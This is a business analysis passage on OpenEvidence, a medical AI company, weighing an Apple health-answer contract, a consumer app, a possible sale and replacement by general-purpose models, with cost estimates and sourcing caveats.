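Apple chose OpenEvidence's technology for its first large study of health answers. If the study goes well, extending the contract would be simpler than rebuilding the system with another supplier. But according to Technopolis News, Apple will decide what to release, "if anything", after the study. The study app is also separate from Siri.

A national launch would be far more expensive than the study. If 100 million people each asked one question a week, that would be 5.2 billion questions a year. At 6 cents each, answering them would cost more than $300 million, about as much as OpenEvidence's entire revenue. Smaller models could lower the cost, but OpenEvidence could not provide the service free, so Apple would have to pay for it.

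At 10 cents a question, Apple would pay OpenEvidence $520 million a year and become by far its largest customer. That would greatly reduce OpenEvidence's dependence on drug companies, but it would then depend on Apple, which could demand lower prices or blander answers that attract less attention from regulators.

### A consumer product of OpenEvidence's own

Little evidence supports this outcome. In 2025 the company's chief medical officer argued against serving patients directly. Nadler told CNBC that 95% of new users hear about the app from other doctors (New York Post, 2026). These referrals recruit doctors cheaply but won't bring in the public. OpenEvidence would have to spend heavily on marketing to compete with ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people already use.

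Ads to lay users would probably not cover the costs, so the company would need subscriptions. One million people at $10 a month would bring in $120 million a year. But subscribers would need a reason to pay for health answers alone when a general-purpose chatbot also helps with work and homework. Patients might trust a tool that their own doctor uses, and OpenEvidence could offer it through hospitals rather than sell it directly. A hospital could send a patient home with access to an app that answers questions about her discharge instructions. This would suit the company's existing contracts better than a mass-market app would, although OpenEvidence has not announced such a plan.

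### A sale

OpenEvidence held acquisition talks with a large technology company in the first half of 2026 or early July, according to an anonymous source cited by PYMNTS. In September, another anonymous source told Business Insider that OpenEvidence might consider a sale that included access to computing capacity, according to IT之家. The source worried that public opposition to AI could slow data centre construction and make capacity scarce. OpenEvidence rents its capacity and planned to spend much of the money it raised in January on computing and research.

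The reports are plausible but weakly sourced. Each relies on one unnamed person, who may have wanted to attract a buyer or raise the price. Business Insider could not establish whether any buyer had shown interest, and the company may remain independent. Nadler said on the record in January that he wanted to keep it independent and would consider a stock market listing after larger AI companies had gone public.

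His view would probably decide whether OpenEvidence is sold. He owned roughly 60% of the company in July 2025, according to a Forbes video on Dailymotion. The three later funding rounds would have reduced that to about 56% if he sold no shares and the company issued no others.

Apple is a possible buyer, and Battelle named it as one in January, along with OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. But OpenEvidence's price would be at least five times the $3 billion that Apple paid for Beats in 2014, for many years its largest purchase. Apple would also acquire a business that sells drug ads, which fits poorly with Apple's privacy promises. Google and Microsoft have more computing capacity to offer, and OpenEvidence already uses AI tools from both. Battelle preferred Anthropic, which has since become a partner. In September the two companies agreed to bring OpenEvidence to doctors in poorer countries in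 Africa and Asia (Landi, 2026, *OpenEvidence partners with Anthropic, Penn Medicine to expand physician access to AI*).

If OpenEvidence were sold to one of Apple's competitors, Apple would have to rely on that competitor for medical answers or find a new supplier, perhaps halfway through the study.

### Replacement by Apple or a general-purpose model

Apple could replace OpenEvidence without most users noticing, because they deal mainly with Apple. After a year, Apple will know which kinds of answers people trust and understand, and it can use that knowledge with any model.

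Apple also has an alternative supplier in Google. The two companies announced in January 2026 that Gemini models would support the next version of Siri. Gemini scored higher than OpenEvidence in the NYU comparison, though two other studies favoured OpenEvidence. If Apple concludes that the difference in accuracy is small, it may prefer a supplier it already works with.

Journal licences are OpenEvidence's best protection against competitors, but Abridge already has some of the same ones, and Apple could easily afford them. Apple would then need a good medical search system, which is difficult to build but feasible for a company of its size. OpenEvidence's long experience with doctors' questions would help Apple less in a consumer product than in one for clinicians, because lay users ask different questions.

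OpenEvidence would lose little income at first if Apple replaced it, because its advertisers pay to reach clinicians. It would lose more if doctors also switched to a general-purpose model. ChatGPT for Clinicians is already free, and doctors who find it just as reliable could stop using OpenEvidence at any time.
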